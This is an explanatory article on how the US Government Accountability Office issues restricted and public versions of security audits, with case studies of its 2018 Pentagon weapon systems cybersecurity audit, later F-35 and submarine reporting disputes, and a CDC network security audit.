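# How the US Government Accountability Office publishes security audits it cannot release in full

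## How a restricted GAO report becomes a public one

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the audit agency of the United States Congress. Congress created it in 1921 as the General Accounting Office to check how the executive branch spends public money, and later laws widened the job to include judging whether federal programmes work. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term. GAO investigates, reports to Congress and makes recommendations, but it cannot order an agency to act. It publishes most of its reports on its website.

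Publishing a security audit in full could help intruders. If GAO's auditors find that a federal network still accepts a departed employee's password, the detail that would help the agency fix the fault would also help an intruder use it. GAO therefore writes two reports. The restricted report gives the full findings to the agency and to readers in Congress, but GAO withholds it from the public because it contains classified or controlled information. The public version presents the findings without the sensitive detail. Some restricted reports never get a public version.

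### What starts an audit

An audit usually begins with a mandate, which is a provision of law or of a committee report that directs GAO to examine something, or a request, which is a letter from a committee or member of Congress. The Comptroller General can also start work without either, but GAO reserves only a limited part of its resources for this (*Agency Protocols*, 2019). GAO gives mandates the highest priority, followed by requests from the leaders of either chamber and from the chairs and senior minority members of committees, and then requests from other members (*Congressional Protocols*, 2017).

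GAO generally replies to a request within ten business days. If it declines, it gives a reason, such as that the subject lies outside its authority, that another member of Congress has already asked for the same work, or that it lacks the staff. GAO also considers whether the body or activity in question receives federal money or operates under federal law, a test that federal agencies clearly meet but many private companies would not.

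Title 31 of the US Code allows GAO to investigate anything related to the receipt and use of federal funds, and to evaluate any programme the government runs under existing law. GAO also has a right to agency records, which it can enforce in court.

Reports that answer a mandate go to Congress and the public as soon as GAO issues them. A member who requested a report may hold it back for up to 30 days, for instance to save it for a hearing, after which the hold ends automatically. GAO also uses the word "restrict" for this hold, which can be confusing because the hold has nothing to do with classified or controlled information.

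### From fieldwork to two reports

Suppose a Senate committee chair asks GAO whether an agency protects its computer network. GAO accepts, and its staff meet the committee's staff to agree on the questions the audit will answer. GAO then sends the agency a notification letter listing the subject, the source of the work, the questions, likely locations and an estimated start date. It expects the agency to hold an opening meeting, called the entrance conference, within 14 days of GAO's request for one. Before auditors visit a site, GAO sends a notice with details of their security clearances and background checks.

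The auditors then do the fieldwork, reading records, interviewing officials and, in an audit like this one, testing the system's controls. Covert tests, in which investigators pose as ordinary users or intruders without the tested party's knowledge, cannot start with a letter and a meeting, so GAO's investigative team follows modified protocols.

After collecting their evidence, the auditors hold an exit conference with agency officials to check the facts and discuss their implications. GAO then writes a draft report and sends it to the agency, which has two tasks to complete, generally in the same 7 to 30 days. The first is to comment on the draft. GAO wants a single agency position on each main finding and recommendation, with reasons for any disagreement, and it prints the substance of the comments in the report with its own assessment of them.

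Agency officials also do a sensitivity review of the draft, in which they decide what is classified or otherwise protected and so must not be published. GAO asks for the result in writing, with the markings and handling instructions that the material requires. The committee chair who asked for the audit has no formal part in the review, but GAO offers the chair a copy of the draft and tells the chair when the agency has finished.

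If the agency finds nothing to protect, GAO issues one report. Otherwise, the full text becomes a restricted report, available to fewer readers. Members of Congress and their staff can ask GAO's Congressional Relations Office for a copy. For classified products, they also need the right clearance and "an official need-to-know", a phrase from a GAO request form quoted in Roll Call's *GAO Releases List of Restricted Reports*.

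GAO usually issues the public version later, as a separate product with the protected passages removed. Secrecy News' *GAO Posts Titles of Restricted Reports* (2015) quotes Timothy Minelli, of GAO's congressional relations staff, on the agency's "usual practice of trying to issue public versions", subject to the audited agencies' classification and sensitivity reviews. GAO does not promise a public version, and it cannot finish one until the audited agency has finished its review.

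An agency must state what it has done or plans to do about GAO's recommendations, and GAO keeps their status in a public database. GAO leaves out any recommendation that the agency deems classified or sensitive, so a reader of a public version may learn that an agency had a serious weakness but have no official way to find out whether the agency fixed it.

### Markings and number endings

GAO restricts a report when it contains classified information or controlled unclassified information (CUI). Officials classify information as confidential, secret or top secret when its release could damage national security, and readers need a security clearance to see it. CUI is unclassified information that a law, regulation or policy requires the government to protect. Readers need an official reason to see it, but not a clearance.

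CUI is an umbrella term, and some documents still carry the older, narrower labels under it. One is Sensitive Security Information, which covers transport security, such as how airport screeners work or which items their machines miss. Another is "limited official use only", a marking for unclassified reports that go to a short list of recipients. Under the 2003 edition of GAO's auditing standards, as excerpted in GAO's *Reporting Privileged and Confidential Information*, auditors could put material they could not disclose in a separate "limited-official-use report". The current edition shortens this to "limited use report".

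Before CUI became the standard term, officials commonly wrote "sensitive but unclassified", or SBU, an abbreviation that outsiders sometimes misunderstood. When GAO spokesman Chuck Young explained the agency's practice to reporters in 2015, Government Executive's *GAO Gets More Transparent By Publishing List of Restricted Reports* printed his remark with "single business unit" in brackets, apparently a wrong guess at what SBU stood for.

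A GAO product number shows whether a report is restricted. In GAO-18-437SU, 18 is the fiscal year and SU means that the report contains controlled unclassified information. The ending C means classified. Some numbers have extra letters before the C or SU, as in RC, RSU, TSU or SPC. GAO's public explanation covers only C and SU, but the final letters still show the category. A public version has its own number without such an ending.

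### What a public version must disclose

GAO's audits follow *Government Auditing Standards*, known as the Yellow Book, which GAO writes and state and local auditors also use. According to *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), the current revision applies to performance audits, which examine how a programme works, if they begin on or after 15 December 2025. Audits that began earlier fell under earlier editions unless the auditors adopted the new one early. GAO's investigations, and what it calls security and vulnerability assessments, follow the standards of the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, a body made up of federal agencies' internal watchdogs. The Yellow Book rule on omissions therefore may not bind every covert test.

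Under *Reporting Confidential or Sensitive Information*, a passage in GAO's Yellow Book, auditors who leave confidential or sensitive information out of a report should disclose the omission and the circumstances that made it necessary. They should also consider whether the omission could distort the results or conceal improper or illegal practices, and reword the report if readers might draw the wrong conclusion from what remains. In the Yellow Book, "should" marks a requirement from which auditors may depart only rarely and with a documented reason.

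GAO's *Report Content* requires a report to state the nature of any sensitive information left out and any significant limit on the work, including an agency refusing to provide records or taking a long time to hand them over. Auditors should also disclose significant facts they know if leaving them out would mislead a knowledgeable reader.

The guidance that accompanies the rule gives auditors considerable discretion, though. They may describe an omission in general terms, and they need not mention it at all if the missing information is not needed to meet the audit's objectives. The Yellow Book gives computer security as an example of a reason to withhold details, because someone could misuse them, and suggests a limited use report that goes only to the people responsible for acting on the recommendations. When a case does not call for a restricted report, auditors may put general information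 in writing and give the details orally. For example, GAO's 2018 audit of Pentagon weapon systems does not appear in GAO's list of restricted titles.

GAO's public versions now use a standard disclosure. A paragraph near the front identifies the document as the public version of a sensitive or classified report that GAO issued in a given month. It names the agency that judged some of the information to need protection and briefly lists the kinds of information GAO left out. It usually ends by stating that the public version has the same objectives and methodology as the restricted one. Readers can therefore tell that GAO has not dropped one of the questions it set out to answer, but not how much worse the full findings might look.

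### The list of restricted titles

Until October 2015, GAO did not index or archive restricted reports that lacked a public version where Congress at large could find them, and some members complained. Young told reporters that members who were not on the committee that requested a report did not always know about it. GAO responded that month by posting a web page listing the reports' titles. It did not announce the page, but Aftergood noticed a new link at the bottom of the homepage. A congressional staffer told him that the idea "was not necessarily universally desired by everyone in Congress" and had taken about a year to settle.

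GAO's *Restricted Reports* page lists classified and controlled products issued since 30 September 2014. GAO promised to update it with each new report. An archived copy from 1 February 2023 has 295 entries, the newest of which is a classified report dated 23 January on medical care for detainees at Guantánamo Bay. It is unclear whether GAO has kept the list current since then.

The following count groups those entries by the ending of their product numbers. Fiscal years run from October to September, so the 2023 count covers less than four months.

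| Fiscal year | Entries | Classified (C) | Controlled unclassified (SU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 43 | 14 | 29 |
| 2016 | 42 | 16 | 26 |
| 2017 | 44 | 14 | 30 |
| 2018 | 38 | 14 | 24 |
| 2019 | 40 | 17 | 23 |
| 2020 | 24 | 7 | 17 |
| 2021 | 32 | 4 | 27 |
| 2022 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 2023 (to 23 January) | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| All | 295 | 92 | 202 |

One entry from 2021, on gun smuggling into Mexico, has no number in that copy, so the last two columns fall one short of 295. About two-thirds of the titles are unclassified. The titles don't support Government Executive's description of the list, at its launch, as made up primarily of reports related to the intelligence community. The entries for 2015 include information security audits of the National Endowment for the Humanities, the Library of Congress and a small fellowship foundation named after James Madison. In the whole list, 28 titles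 begin with the words "Information Security". The fall in numbers after 2019 is sharpest among classified reports. This may be partly because the pandemic kept many officials out of the secure rooms where they do classified work, but that is a guess.

GAO acknowledged from the start that the list leaves out reports whose titles are classified and reports that deal mainly with a single intelligence agency. Minelli explained that inspectors general in the intelligence community generally do not post titles of the second kind either, and he put their number at "likely less than a handful per year". If he was right, fewer than about 40 intelligence reports would have been missing by early 2023. Nobody has offered an estimate for the classified titles. If a title is not on the list, that is therefore only weak evidence that no report exists.

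The larger gap is in older reports. The Federation of American Scientists noted in an update to Aftergood's article that GovernmentAttic.org, a private website, had obtained and published the titles of restricted reports from 1971 to 2011. The site also obtained the first page of every GAO report from before 1972 that was still classified. Neither its collection nor GAO's own list covers the period from the beginning of 2012 to September 2014.

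### What an outsider can request

The Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records and sue if it refuses, does not apply to GAO. GAO has its own rules, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Public Availability of Government Accountability Office Records* (2003). They say its disclosure policy "follows the spirit of the act" as far as GAO's duties to Congress allow.

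To request a record, an outsider writes to GAO's Chief Quality Officer, by post or email, and describes the record closely enough for staff to find it. GAO must acknowledge or grant the request within 20 days. It gives priority to requests that show a compelling need, such as a threat to someone's life or a journalist's urgent need to inform the public about government activity. If GAO refuses, it must identify what it is withholding and explain why, and the requester has 60 days to appeal to the Comptroller General. The rules provide no further appeal. Copies cost 20 cents a page, and small requests are free.

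A restricted security report is unlikely to be released because several exemptions can apply to it at once. GAO may withhold records that an executive order keeps secret for national defense, records about an agency's security practices, records whose release would harm public safety, and records of work requested by a member of Congress, unless that member agrees to release them. The Chief Quality Officer can release exempt records if no law forbids it. But GAO has no authority to release information that an executive agency has classified or controlled, so the officer cannot release the passages that matter most.

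GAO also declines to release documents it got from another agency if the requester might not be entitled to get them there, and refers the requester to that agency instead. This can help the requester because the source is usually an executive agency, which, unlike GAO, is subject to the Freedom of Information Act. If someone requests GAO's notes of an interview with agency officials, GAO lets the agency argue for withholding them and then makes the decision itself.

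### The audited agency's part in deciding what stays secret

An obvious complaint is that the audited agency helps decide what the public may read about it. GAO openly attributes the decision to withhold the reports to the "Executive Branch audited agencies" in the introduction to its list. An agency that has run its network carelessly has two motives for marking a paragraph sensitive, the danger of publishing it and the embarrassment it would cause, and the marking looks the same either way.

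There are still good reasons to let the audited agency decide what GAO must withhold. The agency knows its own systems and can often see that a harmless-looking detail, combined with something already public, would give an attacker what he needs. Classification is also an executive branch power, so GAO has no authority to publish over an agency's objection. Doing so would give agencies a strong reason to stop showing it sensitive information.

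The main protection against abuse is that the agency cannot hide the finding from Congress. The committee that asked for the report can read the full version and hold a hearing on it, in closed session if necessary. An overcautious sensitivity review therefore withholds a great deal from the public but very little from a cleared committee member. The safeguard works less well for members outside the committee. Before 2015, they might not have known there was a report to ask for, a problem the list of titles partly fixed.

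The Yellow Book's test for distortion and concealment is the main protection for ordinary readers. Auditors who think an agency's cuts have left a misleading picture are supposed to rewrite the remaining text until it no longer misleads. How well this works depends on the auditors' judgement, which outsiders cannot check without the restricted text. GAO can also dispute a marking. GAO's *National Security* describes formal and informal processes for challenging classification decisions at executive agencies, and formal challenges can be appealed to an interagency panel. Informal challenges would normally leave no public record, so outsiders could not tell whether GAO often talks agencies out of excessive markings at the draft stage.

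A report can also stay secret long after its contents have stopped being dangerous. In 2015 *GAO opens up about secret reports*, a comment from the Washington think tank R Street, accepted that posting a fresh security review of the Library of Congress's network would be counterproductive. But it pointed to a 1979 report on the Pentagon's laser-guided weapons that was still missing from GAO's website 36 years later. R Street asked GAO to publish a count of the restricted reports that remain hidden, with the reasons and planned release dates. The list as it stood in February 2023 included none of these. It also did not mark which of its 295 titles had a public version, though GAO wrote in the introduction that many did.

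## The 2018 audit of Pentagon weapon systems

In October 2018 GAO published *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (GAO-19-128), a report on how well the Department of Defense protects its new weapons against hackers. The auditors studied reports by military test teams that had broken into the weapons between 2012 and 2017, and did no hacking themselves. The published report names none of the weapons and describes the break-ins only in general terms.

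### The request and the evidence

The audit was the first in a series of reviews that the Senate Armed Services Committee requested from GAO on how the Pentagon secures the weapons it develops. The auditors worked from July 2017 to October 2018 on three questions: why weapons had become so exposed, what weaknesses testers had found in weapons under development, and what the department was doing about them. At the time, the Pentagon expected to spend about $1.66 trillion on its major weapons, a category limited to very large programmes, such as those needing more than $480 million for research and testing.

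GAO drew on two separate samples. The auditors interviewed nine programme offices, each of which manages the development and purchase of a weapon. They chose offices from every military service and included weapons with many connections to other systems, but warned that so small a sample could not represent the rest. They also read reports of cybersecurity tests on selected weapons, including at least one from each service and a mix of types such as aircraft, ships and communication systems. GAO did not state in its methodology how many test reports it read, or whether the nine offices ran the weapons described in them, so the figure of nine is not a count of the weapons that testers hacked.

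Each service has its own test organisation. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees these organisations and reports independently on weapons tests. GAO interviewed all of them, along with the National Security Agency (NSA) and outside experts from bodies such as RAND and Sandia National Laboratory.

Relying on the testers' records let a small team of auditors cover six years of tests in every service, but it also limited GAO to what the testers had looked for and written down. In its covert tests of airports and federal buildings, by contrast, GAO itself chose the method of attack.

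### How the test teams got in

Testers found "mission-critical" weaknesses, meaning ones that could stop a weapon from doing its job, in nearly all the major weapons that went through operational testing in those years. Operational testing comes late in development and helps officials decide whether to field a weapon.

GAO illustrated this with examples from individual systems, which it did not name. A two-person team got into one weapon within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens in real time and could manipulate the system. Another made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete data, and one of them downloaded 100 gigabytes.

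The testers rarely needed advanced methods. The Pentagon ranks attackers on four levels: nascent, limited, moderate and advanced. Nascent attackers have little organised skill and use only public information, while advanced attackers can run long operations with several sources of intelligence. The testers' tools and techniques were nascent to moderate. In some cases, simply scanning a system shut parts of it down, and one team had to stop its test for safety reasons after a scan. Several weapons ran commercial or open-source software whose default password nobody had changed, so the testers looked it up on the internet.

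In another test, the team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. GAO noted in a footnote that a Pentagon test official considered the time needed to break a password or enter a system a poor measure of security. The official explained that a determined adversary can spend months or years trying, so the difference between a few hours and a few days is insignificant. GAO kept the example to show how easily the team got in. The official's point applies equally to the one-hour break-in.

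Some weapons did better. One kept out remote users but failed to stop insiders, who have a login and physical access, or "near-siders", who have physical access but no login. GAO's example of a near-sider is a visitor on a tour of a Navy ship.

A security control could be in place and still fail. One system limited each user to the functions their job required, a standard precaution, but sent its internal messages unencrypted. An ordinary user could therefore read an administrator's username and password and log in with them.

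Programme offices already knew about some of the flaws. One office had corrected only 1 of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment, and the test team used the same weaknesses to take control of the system. Officials told GAO that they had found a solution but had not put it in place, and blamed contractor error. Another team exploited ten flaws that earlier testers had reported.

Operators often failed to notice the test teams. One team went undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed although it made no attempt to hide. When a team rebooted one system to imitate an attack, the operators did not suspect one, because unexplained crashes were normal for that system. On another weapon, the intrusion alarm worked but was always red, so the crew ignored it. Several systems recorded the testers' activity in logs that nobody read.

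Noticing the attack did not always help. One group of operators spotted the intrusion and tried to block it, but the testers easily got around the block. Another group needed outside help to restore its system.

GAO traced much of this to the years before 2014, when the Pentagon concentrated on its office networks and gave little attention to the computers inside weapons. Many weapons began development without a high-level cybersecurity requirement. According to the test agencies, some programme offices then tried to avoid cybersecurity tests, arguing that they should not be judged against a requirement they did not have. GAO concluded that the department probably had "an entire generation of systems" designed without adequate thought for cybersecurity.

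Fixing security flaws in these systems is slow. Officials in one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security updates within 21 days of release, but that fully testing an update could take months. Testing matters more for an aircraft than for an email system because a faulty update could kill the crew.

### What the tests missed, and why some officials doubted them

GAO warned that the weaknesses the Pentagon knew about were probably a fraction of the total. Most tests lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with its weapon. Testers with so little time look for the easiest way in rather than every flaw an adversary could use. They also generally did not test industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as a ship's engines or fire suppression. The tests GAO reviewed did not cover counterfeit parts.

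The setting also limited some tests. One weapon used its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. One team could not use classified networks, and another worked in a laboratory and had to simulate outside communications. Some weapons had not been tested because they were too early in development, because the military had fielded them before it began emphasising such tests, or because officials feared a test would interfere with operations.

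The audit could have made weapon security look worse than it was in 2018. Each test examined a weapon on a particular date, and its programme may have fixed the flaws before the weapon entered service. Weapons also take so long to develop that the results mostly reflected policies from before the Pentagon's reforms. Since 2014 the department had issued or revised at least 15 policies and guides on the subject, and a 2015 law required it to evaluate the cyber vulnerabilities of each of its weapon systems by the end of 2019. GAO judged these steps promising but too recent to assess.

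Many programme officials told the auditors that their weapons were secure, including some whose weapons had never had a cybersecurity assessment. Officials from one defence agency could not provide test results to support this and pointed to a list of controls they had installed, which is weak evidence, as the unencrypted messages had shown.

Some officials whose weapons had been tested made a better argument, telling GAO that the testers had received more information and access than a real attacker would have. In one programme, they said, the testers had asked for details of the system's design. The test organisations and the NSA replied that real attackers have no deadline and may have far more money, so giving testers this help makes a short test more like an attack by a moderate or advanced opponent.

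That reply justifies the tests, but it weakens the impression readers may get from the report that almost anyone could have done the same. If testers began with inside information meant to imitate a skilled opponent, their success with simple tools does not prove that an unskilled attacker could have got in. GAO did not state how much access each team started with, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two people who got in within an hour began with a login. The objection matters less for default passwords, which anyone could look up, and hardly at all for the 19 uncorrected flaws, which officials in that programme already knew about.

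### What GAO left out

GAO withheld four kinds of detail:

- which nine programme offices it interviewed
- which test reports it read
- the specific vulnerabilities of any weapon
- details in the examples that might have identified the weapon

The auditors wrote that they had been "deliberately vague" in places. Their diagrams showed a fictitious weapon, and their real examples were well-known attacks elsewhere, such as the 2013 theft of Target customers' data, in which hackers got in through a heating and refrigeration subcontractor.

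The Pentagon reviewed the draft for security and cleared it for publication. It sent only technical comments and did not dispute the findings. GAO made no recommendations, so the report added nothing to its public recommendations database.

The secrecy exists because vulnerabilities in fielded weapons are typically classified top secret or higher, according to Air Force guidance and Pentagon officials. GAO found that this also stopped officials who assessed many weapons from telling one programme what they had learned from another, so designers could repeat a mistake already found elsewhere. Some ships had nowhere to receive or store highly classified information. Officials responsible for a weapon that connects to many systems told GAO that they did not know those systems' vulnerabilities. GAO recognised that the Pentagon had put protecting this information ahead of sharing it, perhaps because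 the stakes are so high, and cited years of espionage against defence contractors as a reason to take the risk seriously.

### A classified briefing and no known classified report

Press accounts disagreed on what Congress would receive. In *‘Insert 2 Quarters’*, a New York Times story from the week of publication, Sanger and Broad called the document a public version with the names deleted and reported that Congress was getting "the classified version of the report". CyberScoop's *GAO report shows how easy it is to hack DOD weapon systems* reported that GAO would give Congress a classified briefing.

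GAO's wording supports CyberScoop's account. The auditors wrote, "We will provide a classified briefing of our findings to Congress," but mentioned no classified version of the report. The front of the report also lacks the standard paragraph disclosing that it is a public version of a restricted report. GAO's list of restricted titles has no matching entry either, though that is weaker evidence.

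GAO wrote GAO-19-128 from the start as a single unclassified report for publication and left the sensitive detail for a conversation, as the Yellow Book allows. The report is therefore not a public version in the sense used for GAO's other audits.

There appears to be no full text of the report, so a member of Congress who missed the briefing cannot ask GAO for it, and GAO would have nothing to declassify in 30 years. The missing detail survives in the Pentagon's own test reports and perhaps in GAO's working papers. GAO wrote of the briefing in the future tense, so the report does not establish that it took place.

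GAO officials also told Sanger and Broad in interviews that the programmes under review included the Columbia-class submarine and the replacement for the Minuteman missile, both of which carry nuclear weapons. GAO had kept this detail out of print. Being under review does not mean that testers broke into either one, since the phrase may refer to all 86 weapons under development that the story mentioned.

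### How the press and Congress reacted

The press concentrated on the break-ins, and some coverage went beyond the evidence. The Times headline was "Pentagon Fails Hacking Test", although GAO had drawn on many separate tests over six years. The story also compared the Pentagon's intrusion alarms to car alarms that everyone on a New York street ignores. GAO had described one alarm that was always red. The fault was different in other tests, where the alarms detected the intruders but users did not know it.

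Inhofe, the Senate committee's chairman, told CyberScoop that the report had revealed "just how far behind we actually are" in protecting weapons and their suppliers. Jim Langevin, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, was not surprised. He said the Pentagon had made some progress but had moved too slowly, which was why Congress had ordered the vulnerability assessments.

### The 2021 follow-up on contracts

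A Senate committee report accompanying the defence policy bill for fiscal year 2020 directed GAO to review how the Pentagon was protecting weapons in development. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (GAO-21-179, March 2021) covered five programmes. The auditors again withheld the programmes' names, but disclosed more about them than they had about those in the 2018 audit. Defense Daily listed the five as a radar, an anti-jammer, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile.

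The programmes GAO selected had done, or planned to do, more cybersecurity testing during development than earlier ones had. But GAO was now examining the contracts for buying weapons rather than the weapons themselves, and three of the five contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when the government awarded them. Some also had no criteria for accepting or rejecting the contractor's work, or no way to verify it. A contractor has to deliver only what the contract specifies, a point made in the Pentagon's own guidance ("if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it").

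Only the Air Force had service-wide guidance on writing such requirements into contracts. GAO recommended that the Army, the Navy and the Marine Corps each produce their own. The Pentagon agreed to the Army and Navy recommendations but wanted to merge the Marine Corps one into the Navy's, since the Navy Department buys weapons for both. GAO kept them separate because the two services have separate policies.

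The Army published its guidance in March 2022, and GAO closed that recommendation. A month later the Navy issued an instruction with a new section on cybersecurity, but it did not cover contracts. In May 2026 Navy officials told GAO that they planned to finish the missing guidance for the Navy and the Marine Corps by the end of fiscal year 2028. If they meet that date, they will finish about seven and a half years after GAO's recommendation. Outsiders can follow this delay only because the 2021 audit made public recommendations.

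### The state of weapons cybersecurity in 2026

GAO now examines weapon cybersecurity in its annual review of the Pentagon's most expensive programmes. *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 programmes on which the department expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion. GAO found that fewer of the largest programmes than a year earlier had completed key cybersecurity assessments before the relevant milestone.

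Programmes on a faster route, called the middle tier of acquisition, did no better. The Pentagon aims to finish prototyping or fielding these weapons within five years. Four of 19 such programmes told GAO that they had done, or planned to do, the recommended assessments before moving to their next stage. A year earlier the figure was three of 12, but these numbers are too small for the fall from 25 to 21 per cent to mean much.

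Security flaws are cheaper to fix before production starts. But the Air Force plans to run two key cybersecurity tests on the new radar for its B-52 bombers after production has begun. GAO noted that this departs from the Pentagon's guidance at the time.

The auditors also asked about "zero trust", the principle that a network should verify every user and device, including those already inside it. More programmes were applying it than a year before, but most had no strategy for it. The Pentagon wants all its IT organisations to adopt the principle by 2027, but has not yet issued separate guidance for weapon systems. Some programmes told GAO that they predated the requirement or that their weapon had no network connection. In 2018, officials had similarly felt safe because their weapons did not connect directly to the internet, and GAO answered that weapons have less obvious ways in, such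 as radio and radar receivers.

The 2018 audit used the results of test attacks on weapons, whereas the annual assessments rely heavily on programme documents, interviews and a questionnaire. On cybersecurity, the assessments mostly report whether and when each programme scheduled its tests. A programme can meet its test schedule and still be easy to hack, so the 2026 assessment does not show whether a two-person team would now need more than an hour to break into a weapon system.

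GAO's ability to repeat the 2018 audit depends on how much testing the Pentagon does. Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine critical of military spending, reported in 2026 that the administration had cut the authorised civilian staff of the operational test director's office from 126 to 30 and the number of programmes it oversees from 251 to 152. The administration has also proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal year 2027. The services run their own tests, so these cuts need not reduce testing by the same proportion, but they leave fewer people to supervise the tests and report on them independently. GAO relied on the office's annual report for part of its 2018 finding.

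### When the Pentagon marks GAO's weapons reports as CUI

The Pentagon cleared the 2018 report, but it has blocked or trimmed others, including some that were more about cost and schedule than hacking. WorkBoat reported that the Pentagon's security review office had GAO delete figures on cost overruns in the littoral combat ship, a small Navy warship, because of a stated concern that they could affect a competition between contractors. Steven Aftergood, who ran the Federation of American Scientists' project on government secrecy, accepted that some details might be sensitive but argued that the department could have disclosed the size of the overrun.

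In recent years the marking at issue has been controlled unclassified information (CUI). It became the subject of a public dispute in 2022, after the Pentagon's test office produced a CUI edition of its annual report alongside the public one. Stars and Stripes (2022) quoted Senator Elizabeth Warren, who accepted that some findings were properly classified but complained that the restriction would "be abused to avoid disclosure of failures in our major weapons programs". A Pentagon spokeswoman replied that the test director had hidden nothing from Congress, which received every edition. Both could be right, because Warren was objecting to the public's loss of access.

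The Senate Armed Services Committee directed the Pentagon's inspector general to audit the department's use of the label, as Inside Defense reported.

In March 2023 the Pentagon applied the label to a GAO report on the construction schedule of the Columbia-class submarine, so GAO released only the title. The Day's *Pentagon muzzles GAO's doubts about Columbia class submarine construction schedule* (2023) pointed out that the marking seemed to protect little. Nine days after GAO released the title, the Navy secretary, Carlos Del Toro, publicly told a House panel that construction was running about six months behind the contractors' 78-month target, which used up the whole margin before the Navy's own limit of 84 months. GAO's report may have contained other details that needed protection, but the Navy was evidently willing to discuss the delay.

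In the most prominent case, GAO completed its annual review of the production and modernisation of the F-35 fighter, the Pentagon's most expensive weapon, on 25 June 2026. The Pentagon then determined that the entire report was controlled unclassified information (CUI). The public could see only the title, although some members of Congress could read the full report. American Machinist's *Pentagon Blocks Release of F-35 Report* noted that the department gave no details of the information it was protecting.

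South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's story, described the decision as the first in more than 20 years. *The Bunker* (2026), a newsletter from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, quoted Jon Ludwigson of GAO as telling Bloomberg that it was the first time "any of our acquisition reviews" had been found to contain controlled unclassified information (CUI). That can only be true of the yearly F-35 reviews, given what had happened to the submarine report three years earlier.

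POGO suspected that the Pentagon blocked the review to avoid embarrassment, and guessed that it contained new details of poor readiness, rising costs and late upgrades. But the Pentagon had not stopped another critical report on the same aircraft two weeks earlier. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), published on 11 June, found that the F-35 had missed its performance goals and that the Pentagon had paid its contractor hundreds of millions of dollars in incentives since 2020 to improve readiness. If the Pentagon had been determined to hide bad news about the F-35, it would probably have blocked that report too. The withheld review may contain a contractor's confidential data or technical details of the upgrades, but outsiders cannot check.

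The F-35 case is unusual because the marking covers the whole report, which left GAO nothing to put in a public version. In other reports, GAO has withheld one or two figures and published the rest. In its 2026 annual assessment, for instance, GAO printed "Not approved for public release by the Air Force" in place of the software cost for the F-22 fighter's new sensors, so readers can see what is missing and who withheld it. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the F-35 review is sensitive.

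The Pentagon cleared an account of testers taking over its weapons but not an update on the production of the F-35, perhaps partly because the 2018 auditors could leave the weapons unnamed. An attacker can do little with a flaw in an unnamed system, but nearly every detail in a report on the F-35 concerns a known target. If that explanation is right, GAO can publish more about the Pentagon's weapons as a group than about any one of them. Members of Congress deciding whether to buy more of a particular aircraft need a report on that aircraft.

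The marking also affects other governments that buy the aircraft. *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the United Kingdom had not seen the review. Canada plans to buy the F-35, but its defence department would not tell the journalist David Pugliese whether it had received a copy (Pugliese, 2026, *Reports outline litany of F-35 problems, but is RCAF paying attention?*).

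Critics also think officials apply the label too freely. Greg Williams of POGO recalled that, when he worked for a contractor, the general guidance was "when in doubt, mark it as CUI." According to POGO, the inspector general has also complained recently that the department uses the marking carelessly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has asked Congress for broader powers to withhold CUI from people who request it under the Freedom of Information Act. Such a request to the Pentagon is the main way for an outsider to seek the facts behind a withheld GAO report. If Congress agrees, the marking that keeps the report off GAO's website could also give the Pentagon grounds to deny the request.

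## Network security audits of the disease control and aviation agencies

When GAO audits civilian agencies' computer networks, it often writes two reports, one restricted and one public, which it did not do for weapons in 2018. The public version often omits the text of the recommendations, so readers have to judge an agency largely by counts of recommendations.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the federal agency that tracks disease outbreaks and helps control dangerous pathogens. Members of the House, including two committee chairs, asked GAO to examine the CDC's computer security. GAO began work in December 2016 and issued a restricted report on 20 June 2018. It published the public version, *Information Security* (2018), numbered GAO-19-70, six months later, on 20 December.

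### What the auditors tested at the CDC

The auditors examined 24 of the CDC's roughly 750 computer systems. They picked ten because the systems held sensitive data, were essential to the agency's work, would cause severe harm if compromised, or might attract adversaries. One of the ten controlled entry to laboratories that handle deadly pathogens. The other 14 were the network devices, workstations and servers that supported those ten. GAO warned that the results did not describe the rest of the CDC's systems.

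The auditors compared these systems with written standards, chiefly the CDC's own policies and those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets computer security rules for federal agencies. GAO's description of its methods mentions no attempt to break in. The auditors therefore identified safeguards that were missing or badly set up, but not how far an intruder would have got.

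To assess access controls, the GAO auditors checked password rules, compared users' permissions with what their jobs required, and examined the firewalls. CDC staff generally logged in with a smart card as well as a password or PIN, but some accounts on servers, databases and network devices had weak password settings. Some users had more access than they needed, including on a key server. Seven systems whose failure could cause severe or catastrophic harm relied on a supporting system that the CDC had rated, and protected, at a lower level.

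The auditors also checked whether the CDC encrypted passwords and other sensitive data, in storage and in transit, with a method that meets the federal standard. The agency did this for its smart cards but not consistently elsewhere.

Only about 62 per cent of the security configuration settings on the servers supporting five of the systems matched the benchmark the CDC was supposed to follow. Some servers also ran unnecessary services, which give an intruder more to attack.

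To test patching, the auditors compared the installed software with the updates its makers had released. When they visited in April 2017, about a fifth of the network devices lacked 21 updates, and the vendor rated 17 of these critical or high-risk. The oldest dated from January 2015. The CDC's policy allowed 45 days to install critical or high-risk updates on its servers.

GAO found gaps in how the CDC detected security problems. The agency did not centrally collect security data from many key devices, and nobody reviewed the records of who had entered the rooms housing seven of the eight systems it considered essential to its mission. Of the 2,818 safeguards listed in those eight systems' security plans, the agency had assessed only 191 in any depth. For a fifth of the 191, it had relied entirely on interviews with staff, which GAO considers less rigorous than inspecting or testing a safeguard.

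The auditors read the files on the 11 incidents that the CDC considered most significant over 19 months. Staff had recorded the recommended actions for ten of them but not the actions taken. For at least five incidents, the CDC had not kept the system logs.

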